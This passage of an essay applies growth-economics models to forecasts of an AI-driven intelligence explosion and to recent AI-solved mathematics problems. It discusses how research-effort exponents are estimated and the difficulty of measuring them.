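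These efficiency estimates have no matching data on research effort, and a headcount would not be enough. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from computer-vision research that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is about five times as capital-intensive as ordinary American research in science and engineering. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows by 25% a year and their computing power doubles every six months (139% a year in continuous terms). Research effort then grows by 25% a year if only people are counted, and by 82% if people and computers are given equal weight. If efficiency grows steadily at sixfold a year and lambda is one, beta is 0.14 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

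### Why forecasts of AI progress need a constant exponent

AI research differs from the other fields in one important way, which is that its output may become its own input. If AI systems do all the research, software that needs half the computation can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

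Progress speeds up if lambda is greater than beta, that is, if r is above one. With lambda at one, growth is proportional to A^(1−β). The table shows what happens after efficiency rises 1,000-fold, if growth starts at the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated.

| Beta | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold gain, compared with the start | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 times as fast | 2.1 |
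| 1 | The same | 3.9 |
| 1.25 | 0.18 times as fast | 10.3 |
| 0.8 up to a 30-fold gain, then 1.25 | 0.82 times as fast | 3.0 |

In the last row, a forecaster who measured beta early would correctly see that progress was accelerating but would overestimate its later speed about fivefold. The change in beta from 0.8 to 1.25 means that r falls from 1.25 to 0.8. A change of that size would be only 1.5 standard errors in a series as informative as Stockfish's.

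The units also matter more here than elsewhere, because an r of one can be a threshold for AI research but not for TFP or chess. It is the threshold only if A measures how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model, not to run it. If running efficiency rises only with the square root of training efficiency, growth varies as A^(0.5−β) when lambda is one, and progress slows even with a beta of 0.8.

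Many forecasters keep the exponents fixed. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes two influential earlier models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, which use a semi-endogenous growth model to convert research inputs into software efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets lambda minus beta at 0.39. Growth then becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings of software quality, compared with 16.6 doublings if the difference were 0.2.

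*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also relies on a fixed threshold. In its model, each 1% increase in cumulative research changes the growth rate by (r* − 1)%, where r* measures returns from both cheaper and more capable AI. If r* is 1.25, the growth rate rises by 0.25%, and if r* is 0.8, it falls by 0.2%. The paper gives examples of easy gains that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. A constant exponent allows for such gains if later ones become harder at a steady rate, but not if researchers use up a group of easy gains all at once.

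METR's forecast allows for uncertainty by drawing its parameters from a range of possible values. The two changes that most delay the automation of AI research are a higher beta and slower automation for a given improvement in AI. Drawing beta from a range allows for the forecaster choosing the wrong value, but not for the true value changing during the forecast period.

Other forecasters let returns change. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, r falls as software approaches the limits of how efficient it can be, so progress that accelerates at first must later slow down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that a standard model has no such limit, because its diminishing returns work the same way at every level of A. In one sequence it describes, growth could be steady while humans do the research, accelerate as AI takes over,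 and then settle at a faster steady rate set by the speed of the machines. A curve fitted to the accelerating phase would stop fitting as soon as the acceleration began to weaken.

A shortage of computing power could also lower the returns without any change in beta. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers research that needs both AI researchers and computing power for experiments. If extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, adding researchers eventually achieves almost nothing, and progress can accelerate without limit only if phi is above one. That requires a negative beta, which few of the long series in other fields support. An economist who counted only AI researchers would see lambda fall towards zero as the shortage worsened, even though ideas were no harder to find with a given amount of equipment.

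### Solved mathematics problems

Recent AI results in mathematics look like direct evidence that research can suddenly become easier. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's AI models in November 2026.

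Output reached a yearly rate of 64, or 16 times the previous record, but no comparable series exists for research effort. If effort on these problems rose 4-fold, research productivity rose 4-fold; if effort rose 16-fold, productivity did not change; and if effort rose 100-fold, productivity fell by more than 80%.

The available figures for computing costs cover only part of the effort. OpenAI put the cost of finding ten results announced in August 2026 at roughly $2,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. In October the company released papers on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that each result took about three hours of computation on average, and estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. If the model also spent three hours on each problem it failed to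 solve, the total was about 32 hours of computation per result. The company's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis did not come from this standard procedure and probably took far more computation.

None of these figures includes the cost of training the models or the work of the people who built them. They also cannot be compared with the human effort of earlier decades, because nobody recorded how many hours mathematicians spent on the same 100 problems.

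Success rates are just as hard to interpret without a measure of effort. Leech and colleagues note that the model solved about 9% of the problems in October, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. The October problems may have been harder, but the earlier attempts may also have used more computation per problem, since some of OpenAI's previous work used as many as 10,000 AI agents at once.

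Even a complete record of effort would not be enough to estimate the exponent, because it would cover only one jump. A powerful new tool raises theta, and when researchers first apply it to a long list of old problems, it solves the ones that suit it best. The tally also counts minor and major results equally, and a list of 100 problems must eventually run out. To learn how quickly the remaining problems get harder, OpenAI would have to run the same model again on the about 3,600 problems it failed to solve, using a second, measured amount of computation, and count how many more it solved.
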